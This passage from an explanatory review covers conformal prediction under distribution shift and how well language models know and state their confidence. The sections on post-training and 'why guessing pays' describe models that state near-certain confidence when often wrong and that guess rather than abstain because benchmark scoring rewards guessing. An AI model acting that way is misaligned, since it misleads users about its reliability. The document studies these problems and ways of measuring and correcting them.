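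Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with changes that nobody can describe in advance. Their method makes predictions one after another and adjusts the error rate it aims for after each one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the error rate the user wants, αₜ is the rate used to build the set at step t, and errₜ is 1 if that set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

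The long-run error rate approaches the target however the data behave. If αₜ falls below zero, the next set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so αₜ never drifts far outside the range from 0 to 1. It follows that after T predictions

|observed error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

If the method starts at α₁ = 0.1 with the same step size, the error rate is guaranteed to be within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 predictions. After 1,000, the bound is 18 points. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the size of the sets fluctuate more.

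Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict ranges for the volatility of share prices. With a fixed error rate, the ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept coverage, averaged over two years, close to 90%. It could adapt because the true volatility was available after each prediction, so the method is of little use where the right answer arrives late or never. The guarantee is also an average over time, so overly wide ranges after a crisis can offset a run of misses during it.

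Gibbs and Candès also proved a stronger result about shorter periods, but it assumed, among other things, that the size of the shift was known. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes that assumption.

### Removing doubtful claims from a language model's answer

Conformal prediction applies directly to language models when they choose from a fixed list, as in a multiple-choice test. Free text is harder because the number of possible answers is practically unlimited. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, solve this by making the answer less specific. They split it into separate claims, score how likely each is to be true, and remove those below a threshold.

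To calibrate the threshold, researchers have people check every claim in a set of held-out answers. For each answer, they find how high the threshold must be to remove all the false claims. If a false claim scores 0.7, the threshold must be above 0.7, even if this removes a true claim that scores 0.4. The corrected quantile of these values becomes the threshold for new answers. By the same rank argument as before, the probability that every remaining claim is true is at least 1 − α.

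Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. Scoring each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same question worked best. On short biographies, fewer than a third of the original answers contained no false claims. Filtering raised the share without false claims to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

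An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the guarantee can hold even when the answers are useless. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that high targets often led to empty or uninformative answers, even though the models had reference texts to work from. When they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model's answers, the share of answers without false claims fell below the target in some tests, especially in mathematics.

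Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the filter again fell short of its target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target but left many more answers empty. The scores did not separate true claims from convincing false ones well enough, so calibration could meet the target only by removing more of both.

Removing claims one at a time can also leave gaps, because later parts of an answer often depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that using a language model to smooth over the gaps risks adding new false claims. It proposes calibrating how the model generates its answers instead of filtering them afterwards.

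### When the model's settings change

With language models, exchangeability can fail even if the questions stay the same. Companies often store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, or change its sampling temperature, which divides the logits as temperature scaling does. Either change alters the model's probabilities and therefore the conformal scores.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the effect on eight small models with up to about 7 billion weights. They combined three levels of precision with four temperatures to get 12 settings. They then fixed the setting in use at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated under each of the 12 in turn, with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows coverage averaged over the models for three of their four datasets, including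 MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

| Dataset | Same setting for calibration and use | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The softmax formula shows how changing the temperature can do this. Suppose there are two labels, and the true label's logit is 2 points lower. At a temperature of 2, the true label has a probability of 0.27 and a score of 0.73. At 0.5, its probability is 0.02 and its score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.8, calibrated at the higher temperature, would keep the true label at a temperature of 2 but drop it at 0.5.

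The drop on MMLU-Pro is an unfavourable case, because coverage was most sensitive to a mismatch when the temperature in use was low. At the same 4-bit precision, Doula and Mühlhäuser found a mean coverage of 84.2% with mismatched calibration when they averaged over all four temperatures in use. On their fourth dataset, which tests whether models choose the right action on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The effect also varied between models, and in some cases a mismatch raised coverage above 90%, so a user cannot easily predict the error and correct for it.

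If the setting is known in advance, the simplest solution is to calibrate under that setting and recalibrate whenever it changes. If it is not known, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every likely setting and using the highest threshold. This restored the target coverage in nearly all their tests but made the prediction sets larger.

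## Whether language models know and say how sure they are

A filter for doubtful claims is only as reliable as the scores it uses. A language model can provide three kinds of score: the probability of the words it generates, the agreement among several of its answers to the same question, and its stated confidence, which is the probability it writes out when asked how sure it is. These scores measure different things and can conflict for the same answer.

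### Word probability, agreement and stated confidence

A language model computes a probability for each token it generates, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This is the probability that the model would produce exactly those words, not that the answer is right. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "France's capital is Paris" with 0.15. It would then be right 95% of the time, although no single wording has a probability above 0.5. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.36.

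Word probability can also be too high. A model that has learned a common misconception may give it a probability close to 1. If a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning usually determines the answer, so the final words also have a probability close to 1, even when the reasoning is wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with the problem of wording by comparing meanings. They sample ten answers to a question and group together those that imply each other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

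semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

Semantic entropy is zero if all ten answers mean Paris, even if their wording differs. A model asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets might name the right one six times and a wrong one four times, which gives an entropy of 0.67. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

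The grouping sometimes fails. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so the model looked unsure of a date it had right. A more serious limit is that the method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero. Entropy is also not a probability, so converting it to a calibrated confidence requires labelled answers.

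Asking a model to state its confidence takes only one response and no access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not reveal. But the stated number is generated text, so it is not guaranteed to track accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, although only 57.2% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance (0.5), while a measure based on the probabilities of the first token reached 0.701.

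### Early results and the effect of post-training

Early results were more encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Each answer is a single letter, so the probability is not split among different wordings of the same answer.

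For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and took the probability it gave to "True". This probability separated right answers from wrong ones, and it worked better when the model could also see several other answers it had generated. The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. On new kinds of task, these predictions were still informative but poorly calibrated.

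In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Its stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated, even on types of problem that were not in the training data. The researchers also found that GPT-3 was not simply repeating the information in its token probabilities.

Both studies mostly concerned models trained only to predict text. Companies then make such models more helpful through post-training. This often uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the ECE of the model's multiple-choice answers rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found poor calibration after direct preference optimisation, which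 trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The difference in training objectives helps to explain the loss of calibration. Learning to predict text minimises the negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule, while a reward for preferred or correct answers does not encourage calibrated probabilities. Calibration may be easy to restore on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues found that temperature scaling made their post-trained models fairly well calibrated on several tests.

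### What a model's activations reveal

A model may also contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this information in the activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

Researchers in one study had each model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict that share before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the probe's prediction and actual accuracy was 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

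The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer, about what one would expect of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions each for accuracy and confidence, and found the two sets almost as far apart as random ones.

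Miao and Ungar also compared the directions by taking the difference in average activations between high and low values of each quantity. When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity rose to as much as 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell to as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asked for the rating first, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave the number.

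To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes, the researchers rephrased each confidence question in 11 ways, from cautious to confident. They averaged the difference in activations between high and low ratings of the same question, then added multiples of this average to the model's activations while it gave its rating. On a set of mathematics problems, this moved the average stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%.

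The final method uses the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then steers the model's stated confidence towards it. On the mathematics problems, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

A user who can read the probe could report its figure directly, so the practical benefit of steering is unclear. The experiment is more useful as evidence that some of the missing information is already inside the model. Cacioli's results support this, since a probe on the small Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.805. Miao and Ungar's models had 7 to 8 billion weights, and larger models may organise this information differently.

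### Why guessing pays

The way people score a model's answers may make the model less likely to use any information it has about its own accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some factual errors follow from learning to predict text. A model with no information about a birthday can spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. This describes its uncertainty reasonably well, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model without post-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

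Post-training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead. But most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 this is 3 points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

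p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. Abstaining scores zero. A model that is 60% sure would therefore lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6.

This rule rewards a model for correctly estimating whether its chance of being right is above the threshold, but not for distinguishing 76% from 99%, since it should answer in both cases.

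### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A proper scoring rule can reward the whole range of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a stated confidence q. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

z − (q − z)²

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p. The expected reward is then p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

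Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score brings the problem back, even with z included. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

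Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
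| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness alone had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, as a model would if it always claimed certainty. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure lowered the ECE only to 0.34. The Brier term improved calibration far more while barely reducing accuracy. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, the term reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. But an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, so the model had only partly learned a general skill.

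Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify one reason in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before any such training, the three models they examined mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a figure below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using its own responses, and Wang and colleagues show that the pressure to make a confidence value more or less frequent is proportional to how often the model already gives it. If a model states 0.3 in only one response out of 1,000, training does little to make that value more frequent, even where 0.3 is correct.

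During training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model mostly switched between a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Still, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original.

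Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence to the average of its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 that were right. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. They then use equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model also learns to state low confidence. The model learns the reasoning only from right answers.

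With this preparation, the average ECE after reinforcement learning fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight general ones. AUROC rose to 0.86 on the mathematics benchmarks and 0.71 on the general ones.

Cacioli's small model also needed examples of low confidence. Fine-tuning it only on questions that it usually got right reduced its AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509. Including the other questions raised it to 0.774, in an analysis that Cacioli had not planned. The model then almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, and only 77% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence were right. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%.

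### How current models perform

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 commercial models on 200 private four-option questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times and was asked for a probability with every answer.

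A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Ten models did better than this and five did worse. The last column of the table shows the Brier score each model would get if it stated its accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
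| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models tied, but Gemini owed more of its score to getting more answers right, so Claude's confidence added more information. The human tester's confidence added the most. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the random guesser even though its confidence was useful, partly because answers that are right a quarter of the time are easier to predict than answers that are right two thirds of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated the same confidence for every answer.

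The test is small, and one volunteer with a minute per question and internet access cannot represent people in general. The models are also older than those the leading companies were offering by late 2026.

The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, includes newer models and reports their root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors who wrote the questions, reports an error of 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-5. In late November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard had an error of 39%, and the next two had errors of 20% and 51%.

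Much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. A model that claimed certainty about every answer would have a calibration error equal to its error rate. The leading model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, so its calibration error would have been about 45% if it had always claimed certainty, not far above its actual 39%. The second model, with an accuracy of 46.5%, would have had a calibration error of about 54%, but its actual figure was 20%. The third was almost as accurate as the second, but its calibration error was 51%, close to what it would have been if the model had always claimed certainty.

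The way the organisers chose the questions also exaggerates overconfidence. They generally accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time had failed it. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If a test keeps only the 20 it got wrong, the model will look overconfident by 80 percentage points. This affects later models only to the extent that they make the same mistakes as the earlier ones, which may be another reason their calibration errors are lower.

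AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they could have declined to answer. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. In October, the firm had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

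The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate, but it measures abstention, not calibration. A model that attached an accurate confidence of 10% to every guess would still have a rate of 100%, while one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A lower rate also doesn't always mean fewer false answers. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 60 right and answers half of the other 40 wrongly has a rate of 50% and gives 20 wrong answers. A model that gets 30 right and answers 40% of the other 70 wrongly has a rate of 40% but gives 28 wrong answers.
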